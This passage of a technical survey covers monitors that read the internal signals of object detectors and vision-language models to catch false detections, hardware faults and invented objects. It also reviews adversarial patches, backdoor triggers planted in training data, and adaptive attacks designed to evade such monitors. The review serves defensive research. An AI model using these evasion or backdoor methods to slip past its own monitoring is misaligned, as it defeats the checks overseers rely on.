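TRIM reduces each channel to five numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then combines these numbers from four frames, which span 1.5 seconds. The AUROC was 0.686 with one frame and 0.704 with four. It didn't fall when the monitor had to predict errors half a second ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that this may be partly because when the detector misses an object, it often still misses it half a second later.

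These values are too low for a useful alarm. Of the 6,019 frames in the test set, 918 contain an error. At a threshold that catches 95% of these, TRIM also gives a false alarm on 75.9% of the other frames, which makes about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. The detector's own confidence did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects and therefore have a higher top score.

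### Early, late or combined layers

The lidar detectors give the most direct comparison of depth. The backbone of CenterPoint has two blocks of layers, and both lidar studies appear to have read the same two. The last column shows the results for TRIM:

| Layers read | PointPillars, KITTI | CenterPoint, nuScenes | CenterPoint, nuScenes (TRIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the backbone | 0.842 | 0.920 | |
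| Middle of the backbone | 0.837 | 0.933 | 0.661 |
| End of the backbone | 0.804 | 0.892 | 0.694 |
| Neck | | | 0.637 |
| Combined, without the neck | 0.831 | 0.929 | 0.704 |
| Combined, with the neck | | | 0.692 |

In the 2024 study, the earlier layers worked better than the end of the backbone. Yatbaz and colleagues had expected this because lidar points are sparse and the early maps still have a high resolution. But in TRIM, with the same detector and dataset, the end of the backbone worked better than the middle. The 2024 monitor used whole maps, while TRIM uses five numbers per channel, which discards most of the advantage of a high resolution. The two studies also defined errors differently. The ranking of the layers therefore doesn't depend on the detector alone.

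Combining layers doesn't reliably help either. In TRIM, every combination that included the neck did worse than the end of the backbone alone. In the 2024 study, the combination was never the best. But it took only 2 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with 11.5 milliseconds for reading the input to the backbone.

For cameras, Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, let the monitor learn how much weight each layer deserves. LFA (Layer Feature Attention) takes the mean of every channel at four depths of the backbone and converts each layer's means into a vector of the same length. An attention mechanism then compares the four vectors and combines them, with weights that depend on the image. An image counts as an error if the detector misses any object at an IoU of 0.5. These are the AUROC values, with DETR being the transformer detector of Carion and colleagues:

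| Detector and data | Confidence scores | Last layer | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD-100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD-100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

LFA was best in every row, but on BDD-100K it outperformed the confidence scores by only 0.007 and 0.016. Most of its gain over the last layer alone comes simply from using several layers. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, a plain average of the four vectors already reached 0.820.

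The learned weights depended on the dataset. For Faster R-CNN, the second of the four layers received half the weight on KITTI, and the third received two thirds on BDD-100K. The first received almost none on either one. Keser and Knoll suggest that deeper layers are more reliable on BDD-100K because its weather and lighting vary more.

Rahman and colleagues had found a similarly mixed result with filter means. Using all layers instead of only the last raised the AUROC in six of eight tests but lowered it by 0.06 and 0.08 in the other two. The last layer alone is therefore seldom the best choice for a camera detector, but which layers to add has to be tested for each detector and dataset.

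### Comparison with a general vision model

All these monitors depend on the detector's own computations. If the detector's features hardly respond to a person in an unusual pose, they may look the same as those for an empty scene. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) therefore compares the features of a YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general vision model trained on images without labels.

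One network turns YOLOv8's features at three scales into a vector of 64 numbers, $e_d$. Another turns DINO's description of the whole image into a second vector of 64 numbers, $e_v$. The monitor measures the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{e_d\cdot e_v}{\lVert e_d\rVert\,\lVert e_v\rVert}$$

During training, the two networks learn to make the angle small if YOLOv8 found every person in the image and large if it missed one. In use, the monitor rejects an image if the cosine of this angle is below 0.843.

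On COCO, the detector found 64.3% of the people across all test images and 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The monitor's AUROC was 0.93.

Rejecting an image can raise the percentage of people found in the accepted images without the detector finding any more people. Suppose the detector finds 5 of the 10 people in a photograph of a crowd and the only person in each of five portraits. It has found 10 of 15 people, or 67%. If the monitor rejects the crowd photograph, the figure for the accepted images is 100%, but the detector has still missed five people in the crowd.

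Three monitors for out-of-distribution images had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.54, but they were trained only on images without missed people, so the comparison is unequal. A network trained with the same labels on DINO's features alone raised the share of people found to 69.1%, so the detector's features clearly help. Replacing the angle with an ordinary learned comparison of both vectors raised the share to 83.7%, almost as much as the full method. But Zimmermann and colleagues did not test a monitor trained on YOLOv8's features alone, so it is unclear how much DINO contributes.

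They also argue that the method should reject unfamiliar images by default, because two random vectors of 64 numbers are nearly at right angles and a cosine of 0.843 would be almost impossible by chance. But the vectors of unfamiliar images are not random. With the same threshold, the detector found only 29.5% of the people in the sketches that the monitor accepted, and 19.3% in the cartoons. In photographs taken in bad weather, it found 71.4%, up from 66.1% without the monitor.

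### What carries over to false detections

The table sets the definitions of an error beside the results. The times come from different computers, so only large differences mean much.

| Monitor | Layers read | What counts as an error | AUROC | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter statistics | end of backbone | low average precision | 0.80–0.90 | 8 ms |
| Ten-frame monitor | whole backbone | low average precision over ten frames | 0.86–0.93 | 3 ms |
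| Pruned maps | end of backbone | average precision below 0.5 | 0.77–0.92 | 78 ms |
| Lidar maps | input, middle or end of backbone, or all three | any missed object | 0.80–0.93 | 2–11 ms |
| LFA | four depths of backbone | any missed object | 0.72–0.91 | under 1 ms |
| TRIM | two backbone blocks, four frames | missed road user ahead | 0.70 | about 1 ms |
| Angle to DINO | three scales of YOLOv8, and DINO | any missed person | 0.93 | not measured; needs a second large network |

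Only the first three monitors were trained on marks that reflect false detections, and those marks combine false detections with missed objects and badly placed boxes. None of the studies reports how many images with false detections its monitor caught.

The results for LFA, TRIM and the angle to DINO concern missed objects, but a single error can produce both a missed object and a false detection. If a detector reports a pedestrian as a vehicle, the box is a false detection, and the pedestrian counts as missed because no box has the right class. Monitors for missed objects could therefore respond to some class confusions. LFA can't learn to catch a truck reported as a car, though, because Keser and Knoll merged cars, vans, trucks and buses into one class.

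Labels based on missed objects don't capture background errors, in which the detector reports an object that isn't there. An image of an empty road always counts as "no error", even if the detector reports a pedestrian in a shadow. Training on these labels teaches the monitor to approve images in which a false detection might make a car brake unnecessarily.

Images with missed people may also contain more false detections, for instance because a crowd makes both mistakes likely. Zimmermann and colleagues found a hint of this when they measured what share of the reported people were real in the accepted images, averaged over all alarm thresholds. The share was 98.2% with their monitor and 89.4% to 94.1% with the three out-of-distribution monitors.

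Engineers could adapt any of these designs by marking an image as an error when it contains at least one false detection and retraining the second network. The layers and running time would stay the same, but missing labels would cause more wrong marks. Keser and Knoll show a KITTI image in which the detector correctly found distant cars that nobody had labelled. Their rule counts the image as correct, but a rule based on false detections would mark it as an error and train the monitor to report an error where the detector was right.

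## Do the signals survive hardware faults and deliberate attacks?

A detector can also report objects that aren't there because a hardware fault has altered a number, or because somebody has designed a pattern to fool it. Hardware faults are usually random, so a monitor only has to recognise their effects, but an attacker who knows about the monitor can adapt to it.

### How one wrong bit creates false objects

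Computers often store each weight of a network as 32 bits. One is the sign, eight form an exponent that sets the number's rough size, and the rest hold its digits. Cosmic radiation, radioactive traces in the chip and electromagnetic leakage can all flip a bit. A flip among the digits hardly matters, but a flip of the highest exponent bit in a weight of 0.5 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸:

$$0.5\times 2^{128}\approx 1.7\times 10^{38}$$

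Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* that almost all wrong answers from single bit flips in the weights came from the highest exponent bit. Weights lie close to zero, so this bit is normally 0, and flipping it makes the weight enormous.

The filter with the damaged weight moves across the whole image, so extreme values can fill its entire feature map. Every filter in the next layer usually takes that map as input. In the detection head, such values can push scores close to 1 where there is no object, creating false detections, or close to 0 where there is one, creating misses. The detector gives no error message, so engineers call this silent data corruption.

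Geissler and colleagues tested a range check on three image classifiers. They recorded the lowest and highest activations at several points in each network on normal images, then treated any later value outside that range as a sign of a fault. For bit flips in the weights, precision (the share of alarms that were justified) and recall (the share of wrong answers caught) were both above 0.99. These ranges are too wide to reveal many ordinary errors, but a bit flip can produce a value near 10³⁸, which is far outside all of them. For bit flips in activations, recall stayed very high but precision fell, because the networks often still gave the right answer.

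### A few huge values or many small shifts

Poor light or an unfocused lens causes milder damage, in which no single value has to be extreme. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, describe two typical patterns. After a memory fault, a few activations usually jump by a large amount. With noise, blur or low contrast, many activations shift slightly. Here is an invented layer with five filters, each represented by the sum of its feature map:

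| Condition | Sums of the five filters | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Noisy image | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Memory fault | 2, 4, 5, 6, 10³⁰ | 5 | 10³⁰ |

A monitor that used only the median would miss the memory fault, so theirs takes 11 values from each convolutional layer: the lowest sum, the highest, and every tenth percentile in between. YOLOv3 has 75 such layers, which gives 825 values per image. Engineers first record the range of each value on fault-free images. The monitor then converts a new value $q$ to a scale from 0 to 1. Unless $q$ is below the recorded minimum, the formula is:

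$$a=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{q-q_{\max}}{|q_{\max}|}\right)$$

If the recorded maximum is 100, a value of 50 gives 0.27, 100 gives 0.5, and 300 gives 0.98. A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no comparisons, uses these numbers to determine whether there is an error and whether a memory fault, noise, blur or low contrast caused it. An engineer can follow the comparisons that led to an alarm.

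To train and test the tree, Geissler and colleagues flipped random bits in weights and activations, and disturbed images with three strengths each of noise, blur and contrast reduction. They counted an error whenever this increased the number of false detections or missed objects in an image. The table gives precision and recall for three one-stage detectors:

| Detector and data | All layers | Two or three layers |
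|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 96.1%, 98.4% | 93.4%, 96.7% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 97.4%, 99.2% | 92.0%, 96.8% |
| SSD, COCO | 96.6%, 98.3% | 94.9%, 95.9% |
| SSD, KITTI | 96.2%, 98.6% | 92.1%, 98.2% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 96.9%, 98.0% | 96.5%, 98.2% |
| RetinaNet, KITTI | 97.5%, 98.7% | 95.9%, 98.9% |

The smaller monitors use two or three values in total and add 0.3% to 1.6% to the detector's computing time. They usually have to read a layer near the end of the network, because they would miss a fault that occurs after the last layer they read. They should also read a layer in the first half, which helps distinguish disturbed images from memory faults.

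These precision figures would be much lower in a car. Faulty runs outnumbered fault-free ones by about two to one in the experiment, whereas real memory faults are rare. If a fault corrupts one image in 100,000 and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every justified one. Geissler and colleagues also tested the tree only on the kinds of fault it had learned from. They used the detector's own fault-free output as the reference, so if the detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian when the hardware is working properly, that does not count as an error.

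In *DOC*, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) combine activation sums with a self-test. Their monitor adds up the output feature maps of each convolutional layer and stops the computation if the sum is more than six standard deviations above the normal mean. They tested it on a small image classifier with 4,160 simulated permanent faults in its weights. The sums revealed about 98.6% of the cases in which a fault changed the answer. The monitor also stopped about one harmless computation for every two harmful ones.

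In the remaining 1.4% of harmful cases, the sums looked normal. Turco and colleagues noticed that these faults changed the answer only when the two highest raw class scores were close together. So when those scores are close, the system runs about 21 test images with known answers, and a wrong answer on any of them exposes the fault. Together, the two steps caught 99.67% of the harmful cases. The self-test works only for lasting faults, since a brief one may be gone before the test images run. A detector with many boxes per image would also need a different rule for when to start the self-test.

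### Patterns designed to fool a detector

Attackers can create false detections by adjusting a pattern step by step until the detector reports the object they want. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) used an image generator to make logos that look ordinary to people but that detectors report as traffic signs. The logos could also fool detectors they weren't designed on, and printed copies worked in front of a camera.

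More often, researchers study adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that can look like colourful noise. Such patches tend to cause unusually strong activations. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, use this to find and remove them. Their method, Z-Mask, has four steps:

1. It subtracts each channel's normal mean from the activations and divides by the normal standard deviation.
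2. It averages the results over large and then smaller neighbourhoods, so that isolated strong activations fade and connected areas remain.
3. It builds one map from early layers and another that includes deeper ones. The early map is precise but also marks harmless areas. The deeper map is coarser but better at picking out patches.
4. If the areas marked in both maps are active enough, it blacks out the corresponding pixels before the detector makes its final prediction.

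The table shows average precision on COCO, on a scale from 0 to 1, with patches of 150 × 150 pixels designed to disturb the detector's class predictions:

| Detector | No patch | Patch | Patch and Z-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.357 | 0.140 | 0.302 |
| SSD | 0.264 | 0.065 | 0.202 |
| RetinaNet | 0.359 | 0.304 | 0.326 |

Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because a patch hides part of the image. A larger patch with a random pattern lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 0.308 through this effect alone.

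Rossolini and colleagues tested Z-Mask on patches that cause false detections, using APRICOT, a collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed patches. Z-Mask separated these from 1,000 ordinary COCO photographs with an AUROC of 0.986 for Faster R-CNN and 0.987 for RetinaNet. An older method that sums the activations of a single layer scored almost as high, at 0.975 and 0.980. Since the photographs with and without patches come from different collections, differences in style may have helped both methods.

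Z-Mask did less well in a broader comparison. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested patches that hide people from 11 detectors, so its results concern missed objects rather than false detections. Average precision for people was 30.7 out of 100 without a defence, 56.7 with Z-Mask and 76.5 with NutNet, the best method. NutNet uses a separate generative model to find areas that don't look like normal images. Z-Mask's lowest score was 6.4, for a patch used against a transformer detector.

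### Hidden triggers planted in training

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a backdoor. The detector then works normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in the image. The trigger may, for example, make the detector report objects all over an empty scene.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, present DistScan, a method for checking a detector before use. Engineers run the detector on clean images and count the classes of its candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. Normally, each class's share of the candidates is close to its share of the training labels. Training with a backdoor tends to shift these shares, even on images without the trigger. DistScan compares the candidate shares $P$ with the label shares $R$ using the Jensen–Shannon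 divergence:

$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c\ln\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_c R_c\ln\frac{R_c}{M_c},\qquad M_c=\frac{P_c+R_c}{2}$$

Suppose the training labels were 60% cars, 30% pedestrians and 10% cyclists. Candidate shares of 58%, 31% and 11% give a divergence of 0.0002. Shares of 45%, 20% and 35% give 0.047, which would be a reason to suspect the detector.

Wang and colleagues tested 288 detectors, a quarter of them without a backdoor. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger created false objects, made real objects disappear or changed their classes. On average, DistScan correctly classified 97.0% of the detectors as backdoored or clean. This figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the thresholds that maximized accuracy on these same detectors. On another 360 models, which covered other attacks and designs such as YOLOv8 and DETR, the mean AUROC was 0.87.

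The method is sensitive to how it treats candidates with very low scores. The table shows its accuracy with different minimum scores:

| Minimum score | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 96.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.0005 | 100% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| 0.001 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.01 | 91.7% | 97.2% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
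| 0.05 | 90.7% | 95.4% | 71.3% | 78.7% |

Without a minimum score, DistScan is no better than chance on Faster R-CNN, because Faster R-CNN produces the same number of candidates for every class. With 1,000 regions and 80 classes, for example, each class gets 1,000 candidates whether or not the model has a backdoor. A minimum of 0.0005 solves this, but on COCO a minimum of 0.001 removes most of the benefit. Faster R-CNN also needs test images cropped to single objects, because accuracy with whole random images was only about 68%.

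DistScan evaluates the detector as a whole, so it can warn engineers not to use the detector but can't identify which boxes are false.

### Attackers who know the monitor

All of these defences work only if attacks produce unusual values. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can look for a pattern that fools the detector while keeping the monitored values normal. The attacker can often use the same calculation to find out how to raise a class score and how to lower the monitor's alarm score.

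In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images aimed at image classifiers, and evaded all of them. One method, which used a second network to monitor the classifier's inner convolutional layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to fool the monitor, it caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of normal images. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to fool the monitor as well, they defeated it completely. They had to alter the images 34% more than fooling the classifier alone required, but people still couldn't see the changes.

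Keeping the trained monitor secret didn't help much. Carlini and Wagner designed images to evade one copy of this monitor, and 84% of them also evaded a second copy trained on different data. With somewhat larger changes to the images, 98% did.

Another of the ten methods estimated densities in the last hidden layer, much as SelfChecker does at several layers. On small colour photographs, the altered image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, even though the attack was not designed to evade the monitor.

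Rossolini and colleagues argue that patches are harder to disguise because they need strong activations to have any effect. They tested two attacks on Z-Mask, one to spoil the mask and one to prevent the alarm. Patches that did not trigger the alarm did no harm. However, the detailed results are for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, not for an object detector.

In the newer comparison, however, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, can substantially bypass existing patch defences. Defences with complex or random components, or based on properties that all patches share, held up relatively well.

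A fixed threshold is one likely weakness, because if a monitor counts the activations above a single threshold, an attacker only has to make that count look normal. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) therefore uses many thresholds. It sums the channels of the first convolutional layer into one map. At each threshold, it counts the cells above it and the clusters they form, and measures how spread out the clusters are. A small network then classifies the image from how these numbers change as the threshold rises, so an attacker would have to imitate a whole set of curves. In tests with object detectors, SpaNN distinguished attacked images from clean ones with at least 86% accuracy. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested it against an adaptive attacker and describe it as robust to attacks that maximise damage while avoiding detection.

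*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) presents ROSS, a method that adds random noise to an image and bases its out-of-distribution score on the noisy versions. In a test on small colour photographs, an attack designed for ROSS was weaker than a standard attack on the underlying score, with an AUROC about 3 percentage points higher and an FPR95 about 7 points lower. The paper attributes this to the noise, which makes it harder to calculate which changes would help the attacker. But a well-designed attack on ROSS should be at least as strong as the standard one, so a stronger attack may exist. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious way to set up an attack often makes a defence look stronger than it is.

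Many monitors for object detectors have not had even this kind of test. Geissler and colleagues tested their detector monitor only on random bit flips and ordinary image disturbances, and Turco and colleagues tested theirs only on random faults. The main experiments on DistScan don't include an attacker who plants a backdoor while keeping the class shares normal. The main tests of SAFE, BAM and FMap used unknown objects, and those of MetaDetect and the gradient method used ordinary errors. Tests of the PolyYolo monitor, MACS and SelfChecker++ included adversarial images, but good results on images designed to fool a network are weak evidence that a monitor would work on images designed to fool both.

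## Do similar signals expose objects that vision-language models invent?

Unlike an object detector, which can report only the classes on its list, a vision-language model describes a picture in sentences and can name anything it has a word for. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many studies, divides the image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a small network converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the resulting 576 image tokens, followed by the user's request. It then writes the description one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the image, the request and everything it has written so far.

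Vision-language models sometimes name objects that aren't in the image. *GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025) gives an example in which a model described a dining table at a birthday party, although the picture showed no table. *MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) compared captions with the images' labels. Of the objects that LLaVA mentioned, 19% were missing from the labels on COCO and 30% on the street scenes of BDD-100K.

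### Reading an image patch as a word

In its last step, a language model multiplies its internal values by a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, which softmax turns into a probability. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used it on the image patches. If $h_l(k_i)$ are the values for patch $i$ at layer $l$, the internal confidence in an object $o$ is the highest probability of its word at any layer and patch:

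$$c_o=\max_{l,\,i}\;\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,h_l(k_i)\right)_o$$

In one LLaVA caption of a celebration, the internal confidence was 99.99% for "cake", 88% for "table", 57% for "chair", 7% for "cup" and 0.7% for "tv". Jiang and colleagues chose a threshold of 10% for LLaVA, so the cup and the television count as invented.

The image tokens come before the text, and each token can draw only on earlier ones. The caption therefore can't influence the values that the logit lens reads from LLaVA's patches, which makes internal confidence a fairly independent check on the caption. But internal confidence is the maximum over 32 layers and 576 patches, or 18,432 values, so one stray value can raise it.

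Jiang and colleagues compared internal confidence with the probability that the model gave the word when writing it. They used 5,000 COCO images for the first two models and 500 for the others. These are the AUROC values for separating real from invented objects:

| Model | Output probability | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.66 | 0.75 |
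| Cambrian-1 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The large gains in the first two rows come partly from a weak baseline. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested the same two models and got 0.81 and 0.72 from the output probability and 0.88 and 0.79 from internal confidence, a lead of only about 0.07. Jiang and colleagues' baseline may be weaker because they took the highest probability among a word's tokens, while Chen and colleagues used only the first token. Once a model has written "refriger", the ending "ator" is almost certain whether or not the picture shows a refrigerator.

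A second experiment gives better evidence that the image values represent invented objects only weakly. Jiang and colleagues subtracted the direction that represents an object's word from all image patches, then had the model write a new caption. Invented objects disappeared from the caption in 83% of cases for InstructBLIP and 86% for LLaVA, while real objects disappeared in only 16% and 7%.

The logit lens can mislabel an image patch. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that the lens often returns a likely next word instead of what the patch shows, such as "potato" for a patch containing the written word "couch". In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the lens decoded patches in late layers as commas and articles. Words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" appeared only after the researchers removed a component common to all text.

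The lens also shows roughly where an object is, because each patch has its own probability. By thresholding these probabilities, Jiang and colleagues correctly classified 76% of pixels as object or background. Park and Li's method, GLSim, uses the location to check a word. It finds the patches where the word is most probable and measures how similar their internal values are to those of the written word. It also compares the word with the last token of the request, which summarises the whole scene, and takes a weighted average of the two similarities.

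The invented dining table passed the comparison with the scene, since tables are common at parties, but no patch resembled a table. In another picture, a model invented a handbag. A motorcycle's leather seat looked enough like one to pass the patch comparison, but a handbag didn't fit the scene.

### MetaToken

Like MetaDetect, MetaToken trains a small classifier on labelled examples to learn which combinations of signals accompany errors, but it checks words instead of boxes. Many of its signals come from attention heads, parallel units within a layer that each compute how heavily to weight every earlier token when processing a new one. For each of 32 heads, MetaToken records the average attention from the object's word to the image. It also uses ten other values, including the word's probability, its position in the caption and how often the caption mentions the object.

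Fieback and colleagues trained the classifier on 4,000 captions per model and tested it on 1,000. The table gives the AUROC:

| Model | COCO: word probability | COCO: MetaToken | BDD-100K: word probability | BDD-100K: MetaToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

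On COCO, a threshold that caught 70% of the objects InstructBLIP invented also flagged 9.4% of the real ones. Because real objects are much more common than invented ones, more than half of the flagged objects were real. With a threshold that caught 90% of the invented objects, about three in four flagged objects were real.

The most useful signal was the number of mentions, followed by attention to the image. Position ranked last of eleven, but it may still matter, because the third most useful signal already contains much of the same information. That signal adds up the log probabilities of all tokens up to the object, so it falls with every further token.

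### The position of a word as a baseline

Models invent more objects towards the end of a caption. They tend to name large, obvious objects first, and each sentence makes further objects seem likely. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a baseline that divides the word's position by the length of the caption and rates later objects as more likely to be invented. It uses neither the image nor the meaning of the caption.

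They compared it with several internal signals on 5,000 COCO images. SVAR adds up a word's attention to the image over a range of layers, with low values being suspect. *PAS* (2025) adds up its attention to the words already written, with high values being suspect. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These are the AUROC values:

| Model | Entropy | Internal confidence | GLSim | SVAR | PAS | Word position |
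|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Word position is best or nearly best on the two older models. On the four newer models, the best internal signal beats word position by only 0.01 to 0.07, and no single signal is best on all four.

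Attention to the image depends on a token's position in the caption. Each token's attention to all earlier tokens adds up to 1, so a longer caption leaves less for the image. If a head spread its attention evenly over 576 image tokens and 24 request tokens, the image would get 96% of it for the first token of the caption. After 200 more tokens, the image would get 72%, whether the next object is real or invented.

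To measure this effect, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object and recomputed its scores. In a control, they replaced those sentences with filler about lighting and composition, which removed the content but kept the object in roughly the same position. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone explained about 67% of the fall in the GLSim score, 93% of the fall in SVAR and 98% of the fall in PAS. Position mattered less for the newer models.

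The researchers also kept the captions but replaced every image with a plain grey one. A signal that uses the image should then be no better than chance. Internal confidence and the output scores fell to chance or below, but the attention signals SVAR and PAS hardly changed on LLaVA-1.5-13B. When the researchers asked this model to describe the smallest objects first, invented objects appeared earlier and both attention signals fell almost to chance.

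Combining signals improved the detection of invented objects. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, word position alone gave an average precision of 0.51, compared with about 0.23 for guessing. Adding SVAR and PAS raised it only to 0.53. Then adding GLSim and a related similarity measure raised it to 0.61, internal confidence to 0.66, and the output scores to 0.71. On Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, internal confidence and the output scores added little.

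### Attention that shifts between layers

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, compare neighbouring layers, somewhat as layer agreement does in classifiers. Instead of inferring a class, they measure how far a word's attention moves across the image. If $p_i(x)$ is the share of layer $i$'s image attention that falls on patch $x$, the shift is:

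$$K_i=\sum_x p_i(x)\,\ln\frac{p_i(x)}{p_{i-1}(x)}$$

With three patches, a change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives a shift of 0.03, while a change to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) gives 1.17. In Qwen2.5-VL, invented objects had larger shifts on average, mainly between layers 8 and 16.

Their method, CADMP, then finds the largest shift, greys out the 30% of the image with the most attention just before it, and runs the model again. If the word's probability hardly changes, the word probably didn't depend on what was there. A small trained network combines all the shifts with these probabilities. On COCO captions, the AUROC was:

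| Model | Best other method | Shifts alone | Shifts and greying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.742 | 0.803 | 0.826 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.871 |

Most of the signal is in the shifts, and it is spread over many layers. In a separate test on LLaVA, using only the largest shift lowered the AUROC from 0.880 to 0.727.

The lead over other methods is less certain. Wen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.529 for GLSim on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 0.835 on the same model, also with COCO captions. Wen and colleagues limited captions to 128 tokens and Chen and colleagues to 512, but a gap this large suggests that GLSim's settings differed too. Wen and colleagues didn't test word position. The shares they compute always add up to 1 over the image, so the dilution of attention in long captions can't directly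 affect them, but position could still matter in other ways.

### Language habits or missing evidence

A vision-language model may invent an object because of the preceding words or because it misread the image. Chen and colleagues distinguished these causes by giving the model its own caption with a grey image. If the model still predicted the same object, they attributed the error to language.

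For language errors in LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal signals beat the output scores, by 0.12 to 0.24 in average precision. For errors that changed with the image, the internal signals had no consistent advantage. Those errors are the closest counterpart to a detector's false detections, so the good results for language errors are weak evidence that internal signals would help monitor a detector's boxes.

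In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied how often the right answer is present inside a model when its output is wrong. They asked the models about an object's colour, material or shape, such as whether a traffic light is red. They then used the logit lens to check whether the correct word outranked its competitors in the patches showing the object. They estimate that this evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

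That is encouraging for internal monitoring, but the check uses the correct answer and a hand-drawn box around the object, neither of which is available to a running monitor. The study also doesn't cover invented objects, which have no correct patch to examine.

### Comparison with box detectors

| | Box detector | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Output to check | box with a class | object word in a sentence |
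| Filter-wise value | mean or maximum of a feature map | one head's attention to the image |
| Layer-wise value | fit between a layer and the reported class | highest probability of the word at that layer |
| Location | coordinates of the box | patches where the word is most probable |
| Usual test for an error | no matching object at that place | no such object anywhere in the labels |

The last row makes the caption task more lenient. If a caption describes one person on the left and another on the right, but only the one on the left exists, the usual test counts no error. The usual test can also be too strict, since it counts a remark that a park would be nice for people as inventing people. Chen and colleagues used another language model to remove such cases, up to 15% of the object words for some models, and their main findings held.

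Studies in both fields find that the best layer depth varies. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports that attention in early layers hardly separates real from invented objects, and that attention to the image in late layers is sometimes higher for invented ones. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) predicted errors before the model wrote any text, much as whole-image monitors do for detectors. They reached an AUROC of up to 0.93. Late layers at the user's question worked best for most of their eight models, but image features alone worked best for Qwen2.5-VL, with an AUROC of about 0.79.

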